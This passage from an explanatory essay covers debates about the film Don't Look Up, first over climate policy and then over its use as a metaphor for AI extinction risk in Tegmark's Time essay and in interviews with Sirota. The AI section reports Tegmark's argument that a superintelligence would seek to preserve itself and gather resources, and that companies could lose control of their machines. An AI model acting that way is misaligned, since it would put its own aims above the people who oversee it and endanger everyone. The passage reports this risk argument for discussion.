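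Robinson went further in defending the film, writing in Current Affairs' *Critics of “Don’t Look Up” Are Missing the Entire Point* (2021) that some of the reviews could have appeared in it. He imagined people inside the story making a satire about the comet, and reviewers responding that its humour was too broad. Avent wrote in *Look Up* that reading the public discussion of the film made him feel trapped inside it. McKay told Robinson about his own experience with a magazine writer who profiled him before the release, dismissed his alarm about the climate as a midlife crisis and ignored the scientific data he sent. The profile led to about 200 articles about McKay's falling-out with the actor Will Ferrell.

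McKay's story is funny and supports his view of entertainment journalism. But Robinson's reply is too convenient as a general defence, because it turns every bad review into evidence for the film. Yglesias noted in Slow Boring that McKay is so hard on the media that his admirers can dismiss any hostile journalist as offended by the satire. A critic can believe everything climate scientists say and still find the jokes weak. The reply doesn't work at all against critics who wanted to talk about climate policy and thought McKay had got it wrong.

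### Is the press to blame?

Eric Levitz of New York magazine was one of those critics. McKay had said in an interview that it takes guts for a reporter to suggest a giant headline saying everyone is going to die. Levitz replied that it takes no guts at all. His own magazine had run a week-long series on the climate, and The New York Times published large, alarming features on it every few weeks. He argued that journalists at such publications care more about the climate than the average American does, and cover it even though it doesn't reliably bring in readers.

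In Current Affairs' *The Media's Climate Coverage Is Indefensible* (2022), Robinson checked two homepages for stories about the climate. On New York magazine's homepage, he found horoscopes, bath products, the city's best doughnuts and only one article about the climate, which was Levitz's essay attacking *Don't Look Up*. Levitz replied that a general-interest magazine with a small online news team had a 4,000-word piece on the climate on its front page that day. On the Times homepage, Robinson found that only one of the first 50 stories had anything to do with climate change. It was about a wildfire laboratory and gave the role of warming a single sentence. He also found a report on the aftermath of that week's Colorado fires that didn't mention climate change. Still, he admitted that the Times had the best climate coverage of any outlet.

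Robinson had the stronger argument, though his evidence came from only two homepages on one day. The press did give climate change less space than a reader who took its reporting seriously would expect. But he didn't show that more coverage would have lowered emissions, which McKay's diagnosis also requires. Yglesias doubted that it would have. He wrote that if only journalists voted, Elizabeth Warren would have become president with a large majority in Congress and passed a trillion dollars or more in climate subsidies. He thought the voters who hold back climate policy are older, less educated and less urban Americans, who distrust both experts and the mainstream media and are unlikely to change their minds because the Times moves a story up its homepage.

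Yglesias thought the satire of the media works better for dangers that have no political faction behind them. Climate change gets a fair amount of coverage because people fight about it and reporters like fights, but hardly anyone covers supervolcanoes. Even during the pandemic, a $60 billion plan to prevent the next one, which President Biden had endorsed, didn't get into either the infrastructure bill or the defence bill.

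### Costs, countries and allies who disagree

Levitz mainly complained that McKay had left out everyone with a respectable reason to hesitate. *Don't Look Up exemplifies what it is trying to satirize* (2022), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, quotes his essay at length with approval. The characters in the film face no serious technical obstacle. Ordinary Americans don't have to give anything up to stop the comet, and nobody has to decide how much rich countries owe to poor ones. When Isherwell promises that the comet's minerals will end poverty, the audience understands that he is making excuses.

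Levitz pointed out that a coal plant really can make poor people richer. More than 700 million people had no electricity at home at the time, and growth powered by fossil fuels had been lifting people out of poverty in China and India. He accepted that fossil fuel companies had held back existing green technology, but he thought the world still needed better batteries, affordable clean steel and cement, and electric aircraft. Until it had them, he thought, fast cuts in emissions would be expensive, and not only for the rich. The Breakthrough Institute's *‘Don’t Look Up’ Peddles Climate Catastrophism as a Morality Tale* makes a related complaint, that McKay never asks why people unlike himself might legitimately see the risks and solutions differently.

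Part of Levitz's argument has become outdated since January 2022. Clean power and electric vehicles have spread so widely that the trade-off between growth and the climate is now much weaker for electricity and cars than he suggested. The trade-off remains for steel, cement and flying.

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten had much the same argument. One objected that people don't know what to do about climate change, because banning fossil fuels or making them very expensive would hurt the poorer half of the world, and some people distrust nuclear power. Another replied that much of this is disagreement about values and the rest is uncertainty about which policy is best, but that "the status quo is very clearly outside" the range of reasonable answers. The second reader seems right. Honest people can disagree about how to cut emissions, but this doesn't excuse doing as little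 as most governments have done.

Conflicts of interest between countries are a bigger problem for McKay's account, because they can cause delay without stupidity or corruption. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage around the world and one country suffers a tenth of it. Cutting a tonne saves that country $10, so a government that cares only about its own citizens will refuse any cut that costs more than $10 a tonne, although the world as a whole would gain from every cut that costs less than $100. If all governments reason like this, they will all do too little. A comet doesn't create this problem, because a country that deflects one saves all of its own people and would pay for the mission even if nobody else contributed.

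The problem is a little less hopeless than the arithmetic suggests, because cutting emissions can also bring benefits at home, such as cleaner air, and a country saves money when it replaces coal with cheaper solar power. But Yglesias was right to call climate change a "problem from hell", because most of the benefit still goes to other people.

People who want action also fight over what to do. Yglesias described how environmental groups attacked Biden's climate plan because it allowed for carbon capture, and how a coalition of 350 groups rejected the idea of "net-zero" emissions. Friends of the Earth, one of its members, also campaigns against nuclear power. Neighbours who want to preserve open land oppose solar farms. Levitz and the blogger at Lawyers, Guns and Money gave more examples from the American left. Environmental groups opposed a power line in Maine that would have carried hydroelectricity,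 Bernie Sanders supported closing the Indian Point nuclear plant, and two proposals for a carbon tax failed in Washington state. None of these people denied the science, and the film has no one like them.

### What the public wants and what governments do

If leaders and broadcasters are the obstacle, as McKay argues, most people should be willing to act, whereas if the obstacle is cost, as rival accounts hold, people should support action in general but resist paying for it.

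The largest survey on the question partly supports McKay. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their monthly household income to fight it. On average, though, people guessed that only 43 percent of others in their country would give that much. Better journalism could correct this underestimate, but McKay satirises a different problem. His characters don't know about the comet or don't care, whereas many real people care about global warming and think they are in a minority.

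But the respondents only said they would give up 1 percent of their income, and did not have to pay it. Willingness was also lower in richer countries, which have emitted the most per person. When voters in Washington State had to decide on an actual carbon tax, they rejected it twice.

Governments' actions since the film came out don't fit one explanation either. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, which relied mainly on subsidies and so asked voters to give up very little. Every Republican voted against it. McKay had reservations too, and in *Talking through the Inflation Reduction Act* (Roberts 2022), the climate journalist David Roberts tried to persuade him to be happy about it. Before the 2024 election, McKay told Hickman that he didn't expect the result to make a material difference to climate action, because oil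 money reaches both parties.

The change of government made a large difference. In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut short the law's subsidies for wind power, solar power and electric cars, and in January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, the main international climate treaty, for the second time. The change would have mattered much less if donors controlled both parties to the same degree, so McKay was wrong to treat the parties as nearly the same. But he was right about partisan denial, because Republicans did all this while their president dismissed climate change as a hoax, which is very close to what happens in the film.

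McKay's account fits the American repeal fairly well but hardly fits the Canadian one. Mark Carney, a former United Nations envoy on climate finance, abolished Canada's consumer carbon charge as soon as he became prime minister in March 2025, although the government had been returning most of the money to households. He understood the science as well as any head of government, but he abolished the charge because voters hated it.

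### Which experts should people trust?

People who are ready to act still have to decide whom to believe, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought *Don't Look Up* gave terrible advice about that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review*, he took the film's usual moral to be that people should trust scientists, but pointed out that its scientific authorities are often wrong. The head of NASA announces that there is nothing to worry about, Nobel laureates endorse Isherwell's plan, and Mindy makes commercials telling the public that it is safe. Dibiasky is the one who keeps telling the truth, and by then she has left her doctoral programme and is working in a shop.

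Alexander argued that anyone who took the film's lesson seriously would learn to believe a shop assistant who says that every scientist in the world is lying. A person who applied the lesson to the climate might listen to a crank over climatologists. The result would be worse with COVID, because officials said that Pfizer's vaccine was safe and Pfizer stood to make a lot of money from it. A viewer who had just watched Isherwell's scientists lie for profit might decide to skip the vaccine.

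He traced the muddle to two stories progressives like to tell. In one, a brave outsider exposes a corrupt establishment, as in *Erin Brockovich*, where a campaigner takes on a company that is poisoning people. In the other, sensible people with degrees face a mob of fools, as in the comedy *Idiocracy*. Both stories end with the advice to trust science, but in the first, science means the evidence, whoever has it, and in the second it means the people with credentials. McKay tells both stories at once, so his audience don't know what to do when the evidence and the credentials point in different directions.

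Several people replied that Alexander had found a contradiction only because he had the wrong moral. Wright suggested assuming that McKay meant what he put on the screen, which is that many elites deserve distrust. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On "Don't Look Up"*, a reader called Philosophy Bear similarly argued that the film is left-wing, not liberal, and that its message is roughly that nearly everyone with power is bad, and worse the closer that power is to money. Another reader thought the film was about attention, which he compared to common land that everyone overgrazes. In his reading, each person who grabs some attention for a scandal or a joke leaves less for the comet, and even the scientists end up joining in.

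Alexander said he was partly convinced. He conceded that the film never tells anyone to trust science, and that his quarrel was mostly with people who interpret it simplistically, whom he could not prove existed. He probably conceded too much. If the moral is to distrust elites, his vaccine example becomes a bigger problem for the film, because many people who refused the vaccine were distrusting elites.

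A better defence starts with Mindy's complaint that nobody has peer-reviewed the BASH plan. He has a good point, though he makes it badly. Alexander and his readers mocked the complaint, and Alexander is right that peer review is a very low bar, which studies of homeopathy and extrasensory perception have cleared. But the scientists who vouch for the plan work for the man who will profit from it, and nobody outside the company has checked their work. Someone who knows no astronomy can find out both facts.

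Outside checking also separates Dibiasky from a crank. One of Yglesias's readers pointed out that an astronomer who found a comet would post her measurements in a public database, and that others would confirm the orbit within weeks. No government could keep it secret. In reality, astronomers all over the world would soon have backed Dibiasky, so she would not have stayed the lonely truth-teller Alexander describes. Climate science passes the same test, because researchers in rival countries, with different employers, have reached the same main conclusions. The COVID vaccines pass it too, because regulators in many countries, who had no share in Pfizer's profits, examined the trial data.

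This rule doesn't make laypeople independent of experts. When some of Alexander's readers discussed whether an ordinary person could calculate the comet's path, one said he could write the program in a few hours, and another answered that relying on somebody else's software is just another way of trusting experts. The rule also doesn't help much when independent experts disagree. Alexander's remaining objection was that McKay makes everything too easy, because the comet ends up hanging in the sky above people who deny that it exists, and the audience gets to feel clever without working anything out. People can't learn how fast to close coal plants, or whether to build nuclear ones, just by looking at the sky.

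### BASH and the late technical fix

The BASH plan has a fairly clear counterpart in climate politics, but viewers disagree about which technology it is. It reminded Hiscott of carbon capture and storage, which catches carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and buries it underground. She thought the technology might be an essential part of a long-term strategy, but she objected to companies promoting it to put off cutting emissions. Existing projects store a tiny fraction of global emissions and have repeatedly missed their targets. Robinson preferred to compare the plan to geoengineering, and Time compared it to company-run climate schemes.

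When The New Republic asked McKay whether he had been thinking of carbon capture, he said he had in mind the late 1970s, when oil companies knew about global warming and briefly seemed about to act on it. Then they thought about their profits and changed course. On this reading, the cancelled mission is the important event, and Isherwell's machines are only the excuse for cancelling it.

This helps explain how McKay can ridicule BASH and also campaign for carbon removal, which takes already emitted carbon dioxide out of the air or sea. He told The New Republic that developing the technology would take a vastly larger version of the Manhattan Project. By 2024 he was suggesting, in an interview with Hickman, that governments spend about $500 billion on scaling up existing technologies, such as that of Equatic, a Los Angeles company that removes carbon dioxide from seawater. In the same interview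 he scorned people who expect to "innovate our way out" of the crisis, asking when that will happen, given the state of the ice sheets and the Amazon.

These views are consistent. Orlean cancels one rescue to try another, whereas McKay wants carbon removal in addition to a rapid end to fossil fuels, and he wants governments to pay for it. He told The New Republic that there are two conversations about the technology, one among people who sincerely want to solve the problem and one led by oil companies that want an excuse to delay. Economists call this danger moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when you expect to be protected from the consequences. The worry is reasonable because the new methods of carbon removal still offset only a tiny share of emissions.

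McKay himself is harder to place in his own film. Many environmental groups think carbon capture and carbon removal are false solutions, and to them a famous director who promotes a seawater company might look a little like Mindy selling the BASH plan. Yglesias, who also supports carbon removal, used McKay's enthusiasm to show that climate politics isn't simply a dispute between people who want to act and people who don't. McKay and Friends of the Earth both have respectable reasons for disagreeing with each other. In *Don't Look Up*, by contrast, honest scientists argue over technology with people who are greedy, frightened or on the payroll.

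Later events have supported McKay's suspicion of the oil companies, though. In 2025, Congress cut subsidies for wind and solar power but kept the tax credit for carbon capture, and raised it for companies that use the captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil.

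## How did the comet come to stand for AI?

McKay and Sirota made *Don't Look Up* about climate change, and for more than a year after its release, discussions of the film rarely mentioned AI. A few early viewers argued that the comet could also stand for other dangers, but they mentioned AI only in passing or not at all.

### Wider readings of the film

Tyler Austin Harper wrote one of the first such essays for Slate in December 2021, and Mother Jones reprinted it as *If You Think “Don’t Look Up” Is Just an Allegory*. Harper accepts that the film is about climate change but warns that allegorical readings can act as blinders. A viewer who sees only climate change in it will miss how poorly governments prepare for any existential risk. The essay mentions AI only once, as "malevolent artificial intelligence" in a list of risks that also includes climate change, nuclear tension, supervolcanoes,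 pandemics and comets.

Harper came closer to the later argument when he discussed Isherwell. He pointed out that McKay wrote Isherwell as a true believer who expects the comet's metals to end poverty and is deeply offended when somebody calls him a businessman. Harper linked him to Silicon Valley billionaires who fund research on human extinction and also hope to make money in space, and asked what would happen if the interests of humanity and big business diverged. The research groups he named included the Future of Life Institute, whose president, the physicist Max Tegmark, brought the comet into the AI debate 16 months later.

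Yglesias never mentions AI. His "cinema of existential risk" covers comets, supervolcanoes and pandemics. The omission is a little odd, because he also tells his readers to buy *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, who rates AI as the most likely existential catastrophe of the next hundred years. But his explanation in Slow Boring of why people neglect such dangers fits AI well. If these catastrophes happened often, nobody would be alive to discuss them. Because they are so rare, they sound weird, and so does anyone who keeps bringing them up.

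The clearest early mention of AI came from LessWrong, an online forum whose members had been arguing about superintelligence for years. *Don't Look Up film review*, written soon after the release, recommends the film as a "gateway drug" for ideas about preventing extinction. The reviewer thought the comet could stand for catastrophic climate change, AI superintelligence or nuclear war. But he complained that McKay blames a few villains, while real disasters of this kind usually come from coordination failures, in which people follow their own incentives and produce a result nobody wanted.

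A reader who commented on the review agreed that climate change was serious, but objected that nothing about making a film steers the writers towards real dangers. McKay could have told the same story about scientists whom nobody believes when they warn that genetically modified food causes cancer. The objection applies to every later use of the comet comparison, because the story shows people ignoring experts who are right but can't help anyone find out whether a particular group of experts is right.

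Sirota wasn't talking about AI yet either. In *Q&A* (Jefferson, 2022), a Chatham House interview that August, he said the film was about people's reluctance to accept basic science and act on it, and his examples were the climate and the pandemic.

### Laughter at the White House

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

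Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time that the halt should be worldwide and indefinite. His reason, quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, was that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

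On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, she pointed to a blueprint for an AI bill of rights that the administration had published in October. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who complimented him on his delivery. Doocy said the prediction sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She replied that there was a comprehensive process in place, a phrase she used five times in the exchange, and thanked him for the drama before moving on.

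Jean-Pierre's laughter understandably reminded people who feared AI of *The Daily Rip*, and Asher (2023) put it in the headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. But the transcript marks laughter in the room before hers, after a line that Doocy delivered as a joke. In the film, Dibiasky gets angry because the hosts joke about a warning she has given in earnest, whereas at the White House Doocy brought the warning and also made the first joke. Jean-Pierre's repeated "comprehensive process" is a better match for the film, because it serves much the same purpose as President Orlean's promise to "sit tight and assess".

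### Tegmark's asteroid

Tegmark made the comparison at length less than a month later, on 25 April 2023, in a Time essay that is still its best-known version. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) opens with a scenario in which a large asteroid is heading for Earth and half of all astronomers give it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. You might expect people to rush to deflect it, since they have thought about asteroids for decades, both at scientific conferences and in films. Tegmark then says that, according to a recent survey, half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He adds that people have long thought about this danger too, yet the most influential responses had been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

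Tegmark changed the odds as well as the object. Mindy is all but certain of the impact, whereas Tegmark starts with a probability of 10 percent, so his readers have to accept that an unlikely danger still deserves an emergency response. Most people would accept that about an asteroid, which makes the opening effective.

In the rest of the essay, Tegmark sorts the replies he kept hearing into thirteen headings, each phrased as something a person might say about an asteroid. He puts the headings in a single list, but they fall into six types.

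| Type of reply | Tegmark's headings | Nearest thing in the film |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "There is no asteroid"; "The asteroid will stop before hitting us"; "The asteroid will almost stop"; "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us"; "We've already taken all necessary precautions" | People who call the comet a hoax (for the first); Mindy's reassuring commercials (for the last) |
| Delay | "It won't hit us for a long time" | Orlean's wait for the midterms, loosely |
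| Distraction | "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems"; "Don't talk about the asteroid" | The pop star's break-up, loosely; the government's threats to Dibiasky |
| Profit | "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" | Isherwell's mining plan |
| Rivalry | "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | None: countries compete for the minerals, but nobody wants the impact |
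| Resignation | "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid"; "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life"; "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | None until the last dinner, when nothing more can be done |

The denials take up most of the essay. Tegmark rejects the idea that human-level intelligence can exist only in brains. He argues that intelligence is information processing, and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon atoms do it. He calls the opposite view carbon chauvinism.

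Tegmark aims the two headings about an asteroid that stops at people who expect AI to reach roughly human level and stay there. In reply, he cites the mathematician Irving J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark adds that people already use each year's technology to build the next year's, but at a human pace. As machines take over the research, the time for each round of improvement could shrink from years to weeks or hours.

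Some experts had told him that large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to improve themselves so quickly. He answers that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. Humans became more capable by inventing printing, universities and computers, not by growing bigger brains. He also argues that better designs must exist, because Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics after learning from far less data and ran on 12 watts.

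Tegmark uses the West African black rhino to answer readers who think people would be fine anyway. Humans wiped it out because they were more intelligent and wanted its horns and habitat for other purposes, not because they hated rhinos. He thinks a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would similarly try to preserve itself and gather resources, and people would die as a side effect they couldn't foresee.

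He lists four things that cautious people used to say nobody should do with a powerful AI: teach it to write code, connect it to the internet, let outside programmers build on it, or start an arms race over it. By April 2023 the industry had done all four.

Tegmark's example of delay is a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, thought general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less. Until recently he had expected it to take 20 to 50. On distraction, Tegmark says he wants more attention for bias, job losses, surveillance and the other harms of AI, but he compares refusing to discuss extinction for their sake to refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change. He thought researchers kept quiet partly because they feared for their funding,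 and companies because they feared regulation.

Tegmark points out that the heading about profit comes straight from the film. He agrees that aligned superintelligence could be enormously valuable and might end disease and poverty, which is roughly what Isherwell promises from the comet. Tegmark uses the heading about rivalry to mock the objection that a pause would let China win. He calls the competition a "suicide race" in which the only winner is the AI. Some people see machines as humanity's natural successors. He replies that a superintelligence that people stumbled into building would probably have no consciousness or compassion, so nobody should consider it a worthy descendant.

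About half of the thirteen headings have a counterpart in the film, some of them loose. In the others, Tegmark has put the word "asteroid" into arguments about AI. For example, nobody in the film expects the comet to stop short of the Earth or thinks it would be an improvement on people. He therefore took less from McKay's plot than the title suggests, mainly a tone of disbelief and the businessman who wants to keep the comet, though this doesn't make his answers wrong.

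Tegmark's boldest claim is that the film is "an even better parody" of the response to AI than of the response to climate change. He never argues for this directly, relying instead on the list, but two reasons can be inferred from the rest of the essay. First, he thinks the danger from AI is nearer than climate change and, like the comet, would kill everyone, after which no other problem would matter. The next section examines whether he is right about that. Second, governments and newspapers at least discuss climate change, despite its deniers, whereas in his experience most politicians, journalists and even AI researchers hardly mentioned superintelligence. He cites a statement in which past and present presidents of the largest AI society endorsed work on a long list of risks but left out superintelligence.

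The second reason described early 2023 fairly well, with some exceptions. Time had just published Yudkowsky and was now publishing Tegmark. The heads of the leading laboratories were also talking about the danger in public. Tegmark himself quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI describing the worst case as "lights-out for all of us".

Readers who already worried about AI liked the essay as an introduction for other people. *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, called it one of the best pieces to send to newcomers, because anyone can see that an asteroid with a 10 percent chance of killing humanity is bad. Harrison Dupré reported on the essay for the technology site Futurism in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don’t Look Up”*.

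### Sirota interviews Tegmark

Sirota invited Tegmark onto *Lever Time*, the podcast of his news outlet The Lever, soon after the essay appeared. He said he had been afraid of AI since he saw *The Terminator* as a child. He introduced the comparison as Tegmark's and didn't say whether he agreed with it, but he clearly took the subject seriously and approached it through his usual topic, corporate power. Private companies were doing most of the research, and in his experience such companies rarely put the public first unless forced to. He asked why AI had no equivalent of the agency that tests drugs before they go on sale.

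Tegmark wanted to be exact about what his asteroid was: "superintelligence. It's not losing our jobs". He described two dangers. A company with billions of digital workers might become so powerful that it replaced democratic government, and then the company might lose control of the machines. If that happened, he thought extinction was the most likely outcome. He complained that journalists were happy to talk about jobs and disinformation but called the asteroid too speculative and too far off, when in his view it might be about two years away. (Superintelligence had not arrived two years later.)

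He also told Sirota that he had been warning about AI for about nine years and had never imagined that people would respond so feebly. He thought he would have known better if he had seen the film earlier.

Tegmark and Sirota agreed less than they seemed to about who was to blame. Tegmark knew many of the people who ran AI companies and considered them good people, frightened by what they were building. He thought none of them could stop alone, because a competitor would take over. He called this trap Moloch, a name that writers on AI often use for a race to the bottom, and compared it to overfishing, where every country sees the stock collapsing and keeps fishing because the others will. The reviewer on LessWrong had noted that this coordination failure is missing from *Don't Look Up*, where Isherwell has no competitor to fear and could let the nuclear mission go ahead whenever he liked.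 Sirota's suspicion of corporations therefore fits the film he helped to write better than Tegmark's sympathy for the people who run them.

### The alarm fades and returns

Within weeks, the silence Tegmark had complained about partly ended. At the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the organisers kept it to 22 words because the signatories didn't agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted in *AI #14* that nobody laughed this time when a reporter raised the subject at the White House.

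The change didn't last. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes how the panic settled once ChatGPT was no longer a novelty, and how chatbots in 2024 were still telling people to put glue on pizza. Tegmark blamed the companies, telling The Guardian at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 that they had succeeded in distracting the world from the risk of extinction. This time he compared the situation to 1942, when Enrico Fermi built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor under a football field in Chicago and other physicists understood what would follow.

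By October 2025 the dangers of AI were back in the news, and Kurtz (2025), in *Apocalypse Now?*, asked why the media were suddenly so frightened. He had in mind articles such as a New York Times column about a prompt that could end the world. Such coverage made it much harder to compare AI to an asteroid that the press wouldn't mention.

### Sirota in 2026

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a show about the risk of extinction from AI, and names *Don't Look Up* among his ten favourite films. When he interviewed Sirota in April 2026, he cast himself in it. In Shapira's *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI* (2026), he tells Sirota that he is in the position of the film's scientists, passing on a message from Hinton and other leading researchers about something that may be only a few years away. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the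 intellectual work humans can.)

Sirota's views had shifted somewhat since 2023. He called superintelligence terrifying and likened it to contact with intelligent aliens, since humans know how they have treated less intelligent species. He added that he was no technologist and couldn't judge how real the prospect was. The politics made him feel that he was living inside his own film. He complained that politicians were barely discussing the danger, and that the Trump administration had taken up AI only to stop the states from regulating it.

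The second complaint was stronger than the first. Bernie Sanders, Sirota's former employer, had already called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly because humans might lose control of AI, and Sirota supported at least a pause. The attempt to block state regulation resembles the second half of the film, in which the government knows about the comet but sides with the company that wants to mine it.

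Shapira had made a video about the same resemblance. It cuts between Isherwell praising the comet's $140 trillion of minerals and people in the AI industry promising cures for cancer, and includes an estimate that AGI would be worth $15 quadrillion. Sirota credited McKay with the scene where Mindy asks what such sums matter if everyone is going to die, and said that the real conversations weren't satire. The video ends with Altman's remark about "lights out for all of us", which doesn't fit the comparison because Isherwell never warns anybody that his plan might kill them.

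Shapira asked Sirota for his p(doom), which usually means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Sirota didn't know the term, and Shapira explained it as "your probability that we're doomed". Sirota said he was ultimately not a doomer, and guessed that this was because people had lived with nuclear weapons for 80 years without blowing up the world. Shapira replied that a world about to blow itself up would also have a history of near misses, and Sirota agreed. Later Shapira suggested that Sirota's number must be above 10 percent, and Sirota eventually said it was "way higher".

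Sirota gave that number when Shapira asked about doom in general, and they had been discussing nuclear weapons and the climate, so it shouldn't be quoted as his estimate for AI. When Shapira asked what would most likely have killed everyone if there were no humans left in 2100, Sirota said that a few weeks earlier he might have answered AI, but that the conflict with Iran now made him more worried about nuclear war. He also put climate change first among the world's problems, with AI "obviously up there". He used "doomer" to mean somebody who has given up, not somebody with a high estimate, and said he did his work because he still believed that people could change.

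Sirota also expected catastrophe to come more slowly than in films, where it is instant. He compared it to a frog in gradually heating water, although he wasn't thinking of decades. Although Sirota had given McKay the idea of the comet, this view is close to what critics of the film had said about climate change. Shapira argued that AI would leave no such time for reflection. Evolution was too slow for large animals to adapt to humans, and humans would be just as slow compared with AI. Sirota answered that he definitely believed this, so it isn't clear which view he holds.

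He was more definite about *Don't Look Up*, which he said is about whether a society still has the "cognitive ability" to focus on what is important, and not necessarily about climate change, the pandemic or AI. He contrasted this with the 1980s, when *WarGames*, a film about a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war, frightened President Reagan, and Congress later passed laws on computer security. McKay had said something similar during the pandemic, when he decided that his real subject was broken communication. This broader reading lets people apply the film to AI without claiming that its makers foresaw AI. But anyone with a neglected cause can use a story about failing to focus on what matters, as the LessWrong commenter worried.

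Sirota took some hope from polls showing how unpopular AI and the big technology companies had become. He thought many people sensed that something was going wrong even if they couldn't say exactly what. He told Shapira "I don't think we're all at the dinner table" yet, referring to the last scene before the comet hits.

### McKay and other films

McKay seems to have stayed out of the argument about AI. In 2023 he founded Yellow Dot Studios, a non-profit that makes films and videos about the climate, and according to Hickman he also sits on the board of the Climate Emergency Fund. Both of the film's makers still connected the comet with climate change in January 2025, when fires destroyed parts of Los Angeles. Sirota said the fires proved the film's critics wrong. *Adam McKay Says Don't Look Up Was Hated by Cultural Gatekeepers* reports that McKay found it "really small and ridiculous" to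 bring up a film then, but went on to complain about the critics himself.

Other people who warn about AI choose other films. In CBS News's *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), Jacob Coxon said that the development of AI didn't look very different from *The Terminator*. Tegmark's institute made its own short film, which he discussed in Time's *Max Tegmark*. In the film, the United States and China build AI into the systems that control their nuclear weapons, with catastrophic results. Both films are about what AI might do, while *Don't Look Up* has no AI that threatens anyone, so it is useful mainly to people whose complaint is about the response to AI's risks.

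In November 2026 the blogger Alex Wennerberg made the same complaint without the comet, asking why so few people outside a small community take the warnings seriously. His post, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Wennerberg thought that Hubinger had announced this like a fun fact, and that other researchers buried the same message under dry qualifications. At a talk by a critic of the technology industry, he had asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience had laughed.

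## How well does the comet fit the risk from superintelligence?

Comparing AI to the comet in *Don't Look Up* is meant to make people who ignore AI look as foolish as the characters who ignore the comet. Those characters look foolish because astronomers have calculated the comet's path, the government has a plan to deflect it, and everyone knows the day it will arrive. Critics of the film complained that climate change lacks most of these features. Superintelligence also lacks several of them, though not always the same ones.

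### Calculating an impact

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was somewhere between 40 and 90 metres wide, so it could have badly damaged one region but posed no threat to humanity. The odds changed as observatories measured its position over the next eight weeks. *Final Notification* (2025), from the International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide group of observers and modellers, puts the chance of impact at 1.2 percent on 27 January, 3.1 percent on 18 February and 0.004 percent on 23 February. The peak was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chance of Asteroid Strike in 2032 Drops Sharply After Record-Setting Rise*.

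Odds that nearly triple and then vanish might look like a blunder, but the European Space Agency (ESA) considers this pattern normal. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that early observations leave a wide region where the asteroid might be on the day, and the Earth fills a small part of it. To simplify, suppose that the region is a line and that every place on it is equally likely. Then

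chance of impact ≈ diameter of the Earth ÷ length of the line

The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so a 1.2 percent chance means a line about 1.1 million kilometres long, and a 3.1 percent chance means a line about 410,000 kilometres long. New observations shorten the line, and the chance goes up as long as the Earth is still on it. Usually the end of the line eventually moves past the Earth, and the chance drops almost to zero. In this case, a single day's observations with the Very Large Telescope halved the chance.

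Astronomers could also check each other's work. NASA, ESA and a third centre each calculated the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. At the peak, ESA's estimate was 2.8 percent and NASA's was 3.1 percent. When the asteroid faded from view, it still had a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how astronomers found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and ruled out that impact as well.

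The episode supports Tegmark's argument in one way. IAWN issues official warnings once an object more than about ten metres wide has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. So governments already accept that an unlikely disaster affecting a single region deserves an organised response, and a 10 percent chance of extinction would be well above that threshold. But the threshold is useful only because astronomers calculate the odds from measurements. If they were guessing, governments would have to respond whenever an astronomer was worried enough to guess a figure above 1 percent.

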